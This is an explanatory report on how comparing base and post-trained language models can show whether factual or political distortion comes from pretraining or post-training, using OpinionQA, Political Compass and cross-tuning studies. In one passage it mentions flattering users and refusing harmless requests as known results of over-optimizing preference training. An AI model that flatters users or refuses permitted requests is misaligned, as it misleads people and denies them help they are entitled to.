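# Comparing base and post-trained language models to find the source of factual distortion

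## What base and post-trained models are, and what their difference can show

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given a passage of text. It writes by picking a word and repeating the calculation. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. Papers also call the resulting post-trained model an aligned, chat, instruct or RLHF model.

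When an assistant gives a false or slanted answer on a sensitive subject, such as arrest rates by race or the share of women in an occupation, the distortion may come from the pretraining text or from later training. Several developers publish both the base model and the assistant, so researchers can ask both the same question and compare the answers. The conclusions they can draw from a difference depend on how the base model was trained into the assistant.

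### How a base model becomes an assistant

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in documents from the web, books, code and papers. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens that came next more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate checkpoints are all public. The base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" material chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents in a shorter stage. The midtraining mix deliberately included some instruction data, so even a base model, as developers now use the term, does not purely reflect raw web text.

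Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good answers. Barolo (2026) says in *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide to language models for researchers in other fields, that SFT updates all of the model's parameters. Its effects are therefore not necessarily limited to politeness or layout.

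Preference optimization comes next. People, or another model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use those choices to train a separate reward model that scores answers, and then adjust the language model to maximize

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model),

where the reference model is usually the SFT model and β sets how strongly the training penalizes drift away from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones directly. Either way, the training signal is a record of which answers somebody preferred, and preference is only a proxy for truth. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on post-training, lists flattery of the user and refusal of harmless requests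 among the known results of pushing that proxy too hard.

The last stage is usually reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model for answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. This order is a convention, and recipes vary widely. By Lambert's rough figures, OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 instruction examples in 2022, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute, used about a million in 2024.

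In the same lecture, Lambert illustrates the effect of post-training by giving two models the opening words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, continues with George W. Bush, then adds that Jeb Bush was governor of Florida and John McCain a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute trained from that base model, replies in a full sentence that Bush was president, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops. Both models name the president correctly. A base model can stray further from an answer when given a direct question or command, because more questions or commands are also a plausible continuation. Researchers disagree about how much of the measured difference between models comes from such prompting effects.

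### What counts as factual distortion

Factual distortion here means a systematic gap between a model's answer and a known fact. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, and official statistics are a good source of them. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, built a benchmark from ten datasets on the US population, including the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and the FBI's arrest statistics. One question is whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. The correct answer is a percentage, which they compare with the model's answer distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". If a developer does not expose those probabilities, the researchers estimate them by asking the question many times and counting the answers. The benchmark covers occupations and arrests by race and sex, which are among the first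 topics to check for a slant.

Other behaviours, such as refusal and hedging, can be mistaken for distortion. Refusal is the easiest to tell apart, because a model that declines to give an arrest rate leaves no figure to compare with the true one. Hedging is harder to distinguish. *Jagged Judges* (2026) defines it as including opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats about the position in question, and scores it separately from refusal. An assistant that answers "about 88%, though sources differ" has hedged, but it is still right if the true figure is 88%. Refusals also need not contain hedging. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, found none in the coded refusals of 16 models. It is therefore a mistake for a study to combine the two as "evasiveness", and also a mistake to treat evasiveness as a sign of false belief.

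Post-training can also change a model's opinions, but there is nothing to check these changes against. If a model agrees with a statement about immigration policy before post-training and disagrees with it afterwards, the change may be important, but no statistic shows whether the model moved towards the truth. Much of the research on base and post-trained models measures changes of opinion, so it is only indirect evidence about factual distortion.

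Random error is the last of these, and the hardest to rule out from a single answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday three times. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. These errors are scattered, so they don't suggest a bias about birthdays. A distortion would appear as errors in the same direction across many questions, such as repeatedly understated percentages on one topic.

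*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies two terms from psychology to language models. Sensitivity is how well a model tells two kinds of case apart, and a model with low sensitivity is close to guessing. The criterion is the model's tendency to give one answer rather than the other whatever the case, and it is shifted when the model favors one answer.

### Splitting the error in two

For a question with a known numerical answer, let *t* be the true value, *B* the base model's answer and *P* the post-trained model's answer. Then

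P − t = (B − t) + (P − B).

The equation is true by arithmetic, since *B* cancels, but it separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. The left side is the error that a user of the assistant sees. On the right, *B* − *t* is the error already present when pretraining ended, and *P* − *B* is the shift that came with post-training.

Two invented cases show why both terms matter. Suppose that men make up 88% of the workers in some occupation.

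| Invented case | True value *t* | Base answer *B* | Post-trained answer *P* | B − t | P − B | P − t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 80% | 70% | −8 | −10 | −18 |
| B | 88% | 97% | 90% | +9 | −7 | +2 |

In case A, the base model understates the figure by 8 percentage points, and post-training lowers the answer by another 10. Post-training is therefore responsible for more than half, but not all, of the final 18-point error.

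In case B the base model overstates the figure, as it might if its training text relied on a stereotype. Post-training lowers the answer by 7 points, which cuts the error from 9 points to 2. A researcher who recorded only P − B would see a downward shift of similar size in both cases and might describe both as post-training softening an uncomfortable number, even though it made the answer much better in case B and worse in the other. Telling the cases apart requires *t*, because post-training reduces the error only when it moves the answer in the opposite direction to the base model's error and by less than twice the size of that error.

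A model can be badly inaccurate and still show no slant when its errors are averaged over many questions, because errors of +10 and −10 points cancel out. The mean signed error measures slant, and the mean absolute error measures inaccuracy. Post-training could improve one while worsening the other.

There is good reason to expect that B − t is not usually close to zero, in which case the shift doesn't account for all of the distortion. Kalai and colleagues prove that fitting a model to text produces false statements even when the text contains none. Their argument compares writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. If the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model makes mistakes even at sorting, and its rate of false output is roughly at least twice its rate of sorting mistakes. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear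 exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A base model may therefore get a fact wrong because it was rare in the training text, so an error alone is not evidence that the text was slanted. Plečko and colleagues found that the models they tested did poorly overall on population statistics.

The shift can also go either way in real models. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on two judgments with known answers. When the models judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI, post-training lowered their sensitivity on average. When they judged whether statements were true, including some with a negation, several base models answered poorly and post-training corrected their answers. The sign of P − B therefore has to be measured case by case. Neither task concerns a sensitive subject, so the results do not settle which direction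 dominates on such subjects.

### What the shift estimates

P − B isolates the effect of post-training only if the two models are a matched pair, meaning that the developers started from that exact base model to make the post-trained one. Otherwise, the difference also includes some pretraining. The parent is not always the most obvious base release. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, had to choose between two releases of InternLM2, a Chinese model. It rejected the more obvious one, the plain 7B release, because that release had gone through additional pretraining and was not the parent of the SFT model. For SmolLM2, another small open model, the SFT release names a version with an 8,000-token context as its parent, but the base model in the comparison is the published endpoint.

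Even with a perfect pair, the difference estimates the combined effect of everything the developers did between the two checkpoints. It does not isolate the effect of safety data, the examples meant to teach a model to avoid harmful or biased output, although people often read it that way.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), a study of forecasting, gives the clearest statement of this limit. It tested the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 at two sizes, giving all four models the same 100 series of numbers from simulated epidemics. Each series showed the early growth in cases, and the models had to continue it past the point where an intervention bent the curve down. At the longest horizon, the post-trained model's forecast error was at least ten times the base model's on 41% of the series at the smaller size and on 63% at the larger. This never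 happened at that horizon on control series with steady linear growth. These results make it hard to doubt that something in Meta's post-training did damage.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version cannot by itself show which part of post-training caused a difference. Merrill and colleagues write in an appendix that the contrast "bundles RLHF with instruction tuning, safety filtering, and format optimization". Meta's published pipeline does not separate these, and Meta released no intermediate checkpoints. They therefore attribute the effect to post-training as a whole rather than to RLHF specifically. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to safety data, which is a narrower part of post-training.

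Olmo 3's developers published what went into its post-training, which gives some idea of how small the safety portion can be. The SFT data for the Instruct version contains 2,152,112 prompts, of which 110,295, about 5%, come from the three datasets listed under safety. In the DPO data the share is about 10%, or 26,671 of 259,922. Most of the rest is chat, mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and practice in using software tools, and the final reinforcement learning stage uses general chat, mathematics and code. Ettinger and colleagues also started the Instruct model's SFT from another Olmo 3 model instead of the base model, one that had already gone through SFT on long written-out reasoning, because this raised the Instruct model's benchmark scores.

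These shares do not show how much each kind of data contributed to the effect. A few thousand examples about race or crime could plausibly change answers on those topics more than a million algebra problems do. 5% of the data may account for most of the shift on sensitive questions or for almost none of it. Finding out requires a different experiment, such as repeating the training without the safety data.

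Checkpoints from between the stages help somewhat. If *S* is the answer after SFT and *D* the answer after DPO, the shift splits further:

P − B = (S − B) + (D − S) + (P − D).

Different stages of post-training can change a model's behaviour in opposite directions. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the smaller Olmo 3 models gave unsafe answers at each stage. On the Instruct branch, SFT brought the rate well below the base model's, DPO raised it again, and reinforcement learning then reversed part of that rise on one of the two benchmarks. Comparing only the base and final models would have shown a single improvement. The study measured safety, not factual accuracy, but accuracy could also rise and fall between stages. Each stage also changes both the data and the training objective, so a difference between neighbouring stages still combines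 the effects of several changes, though fewer than a difference between the base and final models.

Researchers who accept these limits still disagree about what the comparisons show, and they hold broadly three views. The first is that post-training changes the answers themselves and pulls some of them away from facts the base model had roughly right, so the distortion arises in P − B. The second is that the distortion is mostly in B − t, inherited from the pretraining text, and that post-training mainly changes how it is expressed. The third is that much of the measured shift comes from how the question is asked, because a prompt that suits an assistant may not accurately measure a model that only continues text.

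## The case that post-training changes the answers

On the first view, post-training changes the substance of a model's answers as well as their tone. Pretraining text comes from many people, so a base model should give roughly their mix of answers. Developers then train the model on answers that far fewer people wrote or preferred, which shifts the mix towards theirs. If this happens with opinions, it could also happen with uncomfortable facts.

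Most of the evidence for this view comes from researchers asking base and post-trained models opinion-poll questions, then comparing the models' answers with each other or with those of real people.

### The OpinionQA study

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed early comparison in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* The models are long obsolete, so the results are only of historical interest, but the method is still worth understanding. They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, on topics from abortion to automation. Because Pew records who gave which answer, they could work out how each of 60 US groups, such as Democrats or people over 65, answered every question. They then put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

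The researchers prompted each model with a question and its lettered options, then recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next token. They ignored all other tokens, excluded the "refused" option, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This gave them an answer distribution for each model that they could compare with the distribution of human answers.

Poll options usually have an order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", and a near miss should count for less than a distant one. Santurkar and colleagues therefore measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the probability by one option costs 0.1, and moving it by two options costs 0.2. With *N* options the largest possible distance is *N* − 1, so the score for one question is

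alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1),

and a model's alignment with a group is the average over all the questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

In an invented example, a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options. If a model puts all its probability on the first option, matching the group requires moving 30% of that probability one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, for a total distance of 1.0. The model's score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If it puts everything on the last option instead, the distance is 2.0 and the score is 0.33.

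Later writers took up the comparison between davinci, the largest base model in OpenAI's GPT-3 series, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF. The scores by political ideology were as follows.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
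| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

Agreement with every group fell from davinci to text-davinci-003, but it fell least with liberals, who replaced moderates as the closest match. The closest of the five income bands also changed, from people earning under $30,000 to those earning $100,000 or more.

Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups whose opinions are closest to those of OpenAI's post-trained models resemble the workers OpenAI described hiring for InstructGPT. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. The raters' opinions may have passed into the models through their ratings, which would be the simplest way for post-training to change the answers. But OpenAI did not disclose the data or workforce behind its commercial models, and Santurkar and colleagues do not conclude that the raters caused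 the resemblance.

The post-trained models rarely chose the refusal option, in some cases only 1–2% of the time, so refusals do not account for the change in answers. The tilt varied by topic, and on religion both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives. The researchers also repeated the analysis with other prompt templates and with the options shuffled, although later critics argue that the order of the options still determines much of what such surveys measure.

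### The collapse onto one answer

Post-training lowered agreement with everybody, which would be odd if it had simply swapped one group's opinions for another's. Agreement fell largely because text-davinci-003 gave a single option more than 0.99 of the probability on most questions. For example, it assigned a probability above 99% to approving of Joe Biden. No large group of people, including Democrats, is that unanimous.

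This concentration lowers the score even when the model picks a group's most common answer. In the invented example above, the model that put all its probability on the first option picked the group's most common answer and scored 0.67. A model that gave each of the four options 25%, as it might if its answer did not depend on the question, would be at a distance of only 0.5 and score 0.83.

A second invented example reproduces the pattern in the table. Suppose 70% of liberals and 40% of conservatives answer "yes" to a yes/no question. A base model split 50–50 scores 0.80 with liberals and 0.90 with conservatives. If post-training moves all its probability to "yes", the scores become 0.70 and 0.40. Agreement falls with both groups, and much further with conservatives, even though the model now always gives the liberal majority's answer. The overall fall therefore mostly reflects the concentration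 of probability on one answer, and any evidence of political lean has to come from the difference between groups.

Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's distribution of answers until it approached the group's most common answer, then compared the models with these exaggerated versions. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the exaggerated liberals and moderates. The researchers concluded that its answers were almost a caricature of those groups.

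A flat distribution scores well with nearly everyone, so some of the base models' apparent agreement with the public may arise because their answers depend little on the question. The results for ada, a much smaller GPT-3 base model, are consistent with this. It scored higher than davinci with all five ideological groups, although it seems unlikely that the smaller model represented American opinion better. It was also the only one of the nine models that did not generally move closer to a group when the prompt told it to answer as a member.

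Why would training produce such concentration? Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the mathematics. For a given prompt, the ideal solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's probability in the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, with β again setting the penalty for drift:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

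Suppose the reference model is split 50–50 between two answers, and the reward model scores one of them higher by 0.1 because slightly more raters liked it. With β = 0.1, the odds become e¹ to 1, or about 73% to 27%. With β = 0.02, they become e⁵ to 1, or more than 99% for the preferred answer. A slight majority among raters can therefore lead the model to give one answer almost every time if the penalty for drifting from the reference model is weak enough. Real training stops short of this ideal solution but moves the model toward it.

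Dierking and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose. They used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, each representing one end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained models towards one end at a time. They tried SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions well before the end of the first pass through the data. The shift appeared even when a model had originally leaned the other way, and it carried over to free-text answers and to questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training.

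This is better causal evidence than any comparison of finished products, because the researchers changed the training themselves and held everything else fixed. It shows that post-training can replace a model's default answers with one-sided ones, but not how often commercial post-training does so, since the training signal was deliberately one-sided and GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant before the experiment. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that preference optimization on widely used datasets changed a model's stances little or not at all after SFT, because the preferred and rejected answers express similar values.

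Concentration also appears in open models whose base versions researchers can test directly. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) measured the probability of "yes" on policy questions. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the average fell only slightly, from 55.2% in the base model to 50.4% in the post-trained one, but the spread around it rose from 9.0 to 41.0 percentage points. Most individual answers must have moved a long way towards "yes" or "no", and the two directions largely cancelled out, so the average alone hides nearly all of the change.

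### Whether davinci was the right base model

A more basic problem with the headline comparison is that text-davinci-003 did not come from davinci. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) takes the model's lineage from an index that OpenAI used to publish for researchers. According to the index, OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on text-davinci-002, and built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a model for completing computer code. The index placed all three in the GPT-3.5 series, whereas davinci belonged to the older GPT-3 series.

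So davinci and text-davinci-003 are not a matched pair. The difference between their scores combines the effect of post-training with the effects of every difference between two rounds of pretraining, so it does not estimate *P* − *B*. Newer web text, or a large amount of code, might change poll answers without any post-training. For example, davinci's pretraining text could not have covered the presidency that the Biden question asks about, because OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, before Biden took office. The study's nine models do not include code-davinci-002, the base model that would complete the pair, and *P* − *B* cannot be properly calculated without its answers.

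The same table of scores contains some better comparisons. Two are davinci with text-davinci-001, which also belonged to the GPT-3 series, and ada with its post-trained counterpart, text-ada-001. These may not be exact pairs, since OpenAI warned in its index that models sharing a training method could still differ in their data. Another comparison is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which share a lineage. According to OpenAI, the earlier model had only supervised fine-tuning, and the later one added reinforcement learning from a reward model. The last comparison is between AI21's j1-grande and j1-grande-v2-beta. The changes in score, calculated from the study's figures, are as follows.

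| Comparison | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci to text-davinci-003 | −0.111 | −0.087 | −0.053 | −0.057 |
| davinci to text-davinci-001 | −0.075 | −0.076 | −0.059 | −0.060 |
| ada to text-ada-001 | −0.109 | −0.116 | −0.102 | −0.103 |
| text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 | −0.073 | −0.058 | −0.046 | −0.050 |
| j1-grande to j1-grande-v2-beta | −0.027 | −0.006 | +0.002 | +0.002 |

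In the main comparison, agreement fell by 0.058 more with very conservative people than with liberals. Between davinci and text-davinci-001, that difference is only 0.016, and moderates remain the closest group, just ahead of liberals. Between ada and text-ada-001, it is 0.007, and the post-trained model is closest to conservatives. With these better pairs, agreement still falls in general, but most of the liberal tilt disappears.

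Some of the tilt reappears between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, with a difference of 0.027, about half the headline figure. If OpenAI's index describes the lineage correctly, this part can't come from davinci's pretraining. It is the study's best support for the claim that RLHF in particular moved OpenAI's models towards liberal answers.

Human feedback did not have the same effect at both companies. The AI21 model barely changed. Its agreement with liberals rose by 0.002 and its agreement with very conservative people fell by 0.027, and Santurkar and colleagues describe its behaviour as similar to that of the base models. AI21 may have trained it more lightly or with different raters. It is also possible that j1-grande, the supposed base model, had already received some instruction training, since AI21's documentation was incomplete.

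### Political bias in open models

Open-weight models avoid the lineage problem, because their developers publish the base and post-trained versions together. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tested 11 models, including base and post-trained versions from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 89 political statements from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and the World Values Survey, which political scientists designed and tested.

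They also addressed two common complaints about earlier work, that it forced models to choose an option and that it relied on a single prompt. They used three versions of each statement (the original, a rewording, and a reversal that expressed the opposite politics) and combined each version with ten openings, which ranged from "Give your opinion on the provided statement" to no opening. This gave 30 prompts per statement. Only one opening asked for a number on a scale, and the other nine invited free text. A separate trained classifier sorted the 88,110 responses into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated.

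For each side of politics, the researchers took the share of relevant answers that agreed with that side's statements and subtracted the share that disagreed. The overall measure is then

(bias towards the right − bias towards the left) / 2,

which runs from −1 for a model entirely on the left to +1 for one entirely on the right. A model that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% has a left bias of 0.5. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, its right bias is −0.3, and the overall score is −0.4.

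The base models all scored around zero. In all three families, the post-trained versions were clearly to the left of the base models on both economic and cultural questions, though none was near the extreme. The pattern held across the different openings. OpenAI's GPT-4, for which there was no base model to compare, was close to the centre, so post-training evidently does not always produce a left-leaning assistant.

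This is stronger evidence than the davinci comparison that post-training changes the answers, because the models came from three developers in different countries, the answers were mostly in free text, and the shift went the same way each time. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the left lean in earlier studies may come from forcing models to choose, since the post-trained model it tested wrote balanced answers to all 84 open prompts. That objection applies less to Faulborn and colleagues, who mostly did not force a choice.

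The results for the base models are the weak point. The researchers discarded many of these models' answers because the classifier rated them as unrelated to the statement or could not label them with 90% confidence, which left wide margins of error. The score of zero is also ambiguous, because a model would score zero if it had moderate views, agreed with every statement and its reversal, or answered at random.

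The results for individual prompts suggest that the base models had no stable political position. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model appeared moderately left-wing when the prompt said "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right-wing when it said "Please respond to the provided statement". The average of such answers can be near the centre even if the model never gave a centrist answer. The post-trained versions varied much less, so post-training may have given these models a political position rather than moved them from one position to another.

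This also matters for facts, because the first view holds only if the base model had something roughly right that post-training removed. A base model whose answer changes sides depending on how the request is worded is not a good example of that.

Some newer comparisons found a different kind of change. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tests political stances with politicians' social media posts, compared base and post-trained versions of models from three families. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma 3 12B, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen2.5 14B. Gemma's overall agreement score fell from 60.8% to 49.5%, but nearly all of that drop came from the shift to neutral answers. With neutral and unsure answers left out, the score was 67.8% before post-training and 68.2% after, so when Gemma did take a side, its answers were about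 as consistent as before.

Whether post-training appears to change a model's values can depend on how they are measured. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) measured the values of matched pairs of base and post-trained models in two ways, and the change seen on a standard questionnaire did not consistently appear on the other measure. A shift after post-training may also follow a lean already present in the pretraining data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that the pretraining and post-training documents it examined leaned the same way on all eight policy issues, and that the SFT data leaned significantly more strongly on five of them.

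### Cultural norms, where models moved in different directions

If post-training changes answers because of particular developers' choices, its effects should differ between developers. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found such differences on a subject outside party politics. They built 318,720 short scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with what somebody would rather do. For instance, a guest at a meal in India can wait for the host to begin, as custom expects, or start while the food is hot. The model must choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

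The researchers ran the base and post-trained versions of each open model whose developer had published both. Post-training made Llama 3.1 8B considerably more likely to allow the personal preference, and Qwen3 4B slightly more likely. It shifted DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B towards custom, with Mistral shifting furthest. With a plain prompt, the post-trained Llama allowed the preference in about 33% of cases and the post-trained Mistral in 0.02%.

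This makes it hard to treat the measured shift as a by-product of turning any text predictor into an assistant. Random guessing by the base models also seems an unlikely explanation, at least for Llama. The researchers randomized the order of the options, so a model that guessed would have allowed the preference about half the time. Llama's rate was only about a third even after post-training raised it.

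The cause of the difference between developers is much less clear. Borah and colleagues compared the descriptions developers publish with their models. Meta describes Llama's post-training as aligning it with human preferences for helpfulness and safety, which might encourage the model to defer to what an individual wants. Mistral AI presents its model mainly as a fine-tuned version of the base. The researchers call this comparison correlational. The descriptions are brief and do not disclose the full training data, so they can suggest an explanation but can't really test one.

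Llama and Mistral moved apart, but no one can say which models improved, because the scenarios have no correct answer. Following a custom and ignoring it can both be reasonable. When Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in five countries about a sample of the scenarios, people disagreed most about customs in their own country.

### From opinion to fact

Even a well-measured shift in survey answers is not by itself a factual distortion, because opinions have no true value *t*. Pew's figures cannot stand in for *t*, since they measure what share of Americans approve, while the prompt is about whether one approves. "What share of Americans approve of the president?" would be a factual question, but OpinionQA does not include it.

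The best argument for extending the result to facts is that preference training does not treat facts and opinions separately. It raises the probability of whatever answer earns more reward. If raters prefer a reply that understates a difference in arrest rates, the model will learn to understate it, by the same process that taught it to express approval of Biden. Merrill and colleagues have already shown with epidemic forecasts that something in post-training can make answers to questions with known answers much less accurate, although the subject was not sensitive.

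There are two reasons to expect post-training to affect facts less than opinions. First, raters can look up a statistic and mark down a reply that gets it wrong, so the reward may favour the truth, while opinions have no comparable check. Second, the RLHF formula multiplies the old probability, so an answer with a high starting probability is harder to displace. With the reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.1 used earlier, an answer that began at 50% rose to 73%, but a softened falsehood that began at 5%, against 95% for the truth, would rise only to about 13%. With β = 0.02 it would reach 89%, so strong enough pressure could still overturn a fact that the base model had right. The facts most at risk would be those for which the base model gave no answer a high probability, and in those cases it is less clear that post-training removed a correct answer.

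Concentration can also create a factual error when researchers read a percentage off the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as Plečko and colleagues do. Suppose that 20% of a group have used a drug, and a base model gives "yes" a probability of 30%. If post-training concentrates the answer on "no" and leaves "yes" with 1%, an overestimate of 10 percentage points becomes an underestimate of 19. But the same post-trained model might write "about 20%" when a user asks for the figure, so the error in its probabilities would not show that it gives users a false statistic. To show that post-training has this effect, researchers need to find that it moves the written figure away from the true one.

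## The case that the distortion comes from pretraining

A language model gets most of its facts from pretraining, because the post-training data is tiny by comparison and mostly about other things. On the view that pretraining is the main source of distortion, post-training can bring out, amplify or mute what a base model has learned, but it adds little. If an assistant gets the share of women among engineers wrong, the pretraining data is the first place to look for the cause.

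Base and post-trained models often answer very differently. On this view, this happens because a base model gives some probability to many different answers, and post-training can select one and make it dominant without teaching the model anything new. A large P − B is therefore compatible with an answer that came from pretraining.

### How post-training selects from what pretraining supplied

The clearest demonstration of selection comes from mathematics. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) controlled all the pretraining data by training small models from scratch on mathematical text mixed with three collections of solved problems. Each collection had a recognizable format, two using code and one using ordinary prose. They then ran reinforcement learning on school-level word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

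The reward did not depend on format, yet the models came to use one format almost exclusively. In one run, 62% of the answers before reinforcement learning followed one code format and 28% followed another. The less common format became dominant during the first pass through the problems. That format was already in the pretraining data, but someone comparing the model's answers before and after could wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning had taught it a new way to solve problems.

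*Select and Improve* (2026) supports the same explanation with models that had learned two styles of reasoning before reinforcement learning. Afterward, the share of answers in one style closely matched the share of reinforcement learning problems that suited it. The choice of post-training problems determined how often each style appeared.

Preference optimization could make a softened figure the model's usual answer, as it can with a format or reasoning style, if the base model already gave that figure some probability, although formats and reasoning styles are not facts. The falsehood would then have come from the pretraining text, and post-training would have caused the assistant to state it. People who disagree about the "source" of a distortion may mean different things by the word.

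Pretraining can also affect the preferences used in RLHF, because developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, and it may inherit that model's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with the same preference data and settings. They used these models to score every token in the vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama reward models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma ones favored words about love and relationships.

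With about 77,000 human comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built from Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after that many. The starting models had already been instruction-trained, but Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities of the purely pretrained versions. Some of the shift counted as post-training in P − B may therefore come from the pretraining of the model that scored the answers.

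### Cross-tuning

We can't learn what a different base model or different post-training data would have done by comparing one base model with its post-trained version. Comparing assistants from two developers doesn't solve the problem, because both the base and the data differ. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two by swapping the post-training data between models, a method they call cross-tuning.

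They applied it to cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment that psychologists first described in people. Anchoring, for example, means letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. One test asks a model to play a manager and decide how much of a budget of testing equipment to allocate to a project. A second version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model shifted in the direction typical of people, and zero means the extra number made no difference.

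The experiment had five steps.

1. The researchers chose two base models, OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and Google's T5-11B. The official post-trained versions had used different instruction datasets and showed opposite tendencies on some biases. OLMo's dataset was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5's was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks.
2. They fine-tuned each base model on each dataset, which gave four combinations.
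3. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 12 models in all. A seed determines chance details of training, such as the order of the examples.
4. They measured 32 biases in each model and treated the list of scores as that model's bias profile.
5. They grouped the profiles by base model, then by dataset, and measured which grouping fitted better.

OLMo trained on Flan should resemble T5 trained on Flan if its biases came from the instruction data, or OLMo trained on Tulu-2 if they came from the base model.

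One measure of fit is the silhouette score, which compares how close each model is to its own group and to the other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near zero means the groups barely differ. The researchers calculated it for profiles of 32 overall scores and for more detailed profiles with a score for each test scenario. For comparison, they also used a standard algorithm, K-means, to sort the models into two groups without information about how the models were trained.

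| How the models were grouped | Silhouette, overall scores | Silhouette, scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 |

Grouping by base model fitted better than grouping by dataset in both columns, and at least as well as the groups K-means found. It also beat at least 95 of 100 random regroupings in both columns, while grouping by dataset did so only with the detailed profiles.

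A silhouette of 0.104 is still low. On the overall scores, models from different bases were on average only about 12% farther apart than models from the same base. The base model mattered more than the dataset, but models with the same base still differed a great deal. The pattern also varied between biases, as two rows from the study's average scores show.

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
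|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Loss aversion | +0.19 | −0.09 | +0.17 | −0.02 |

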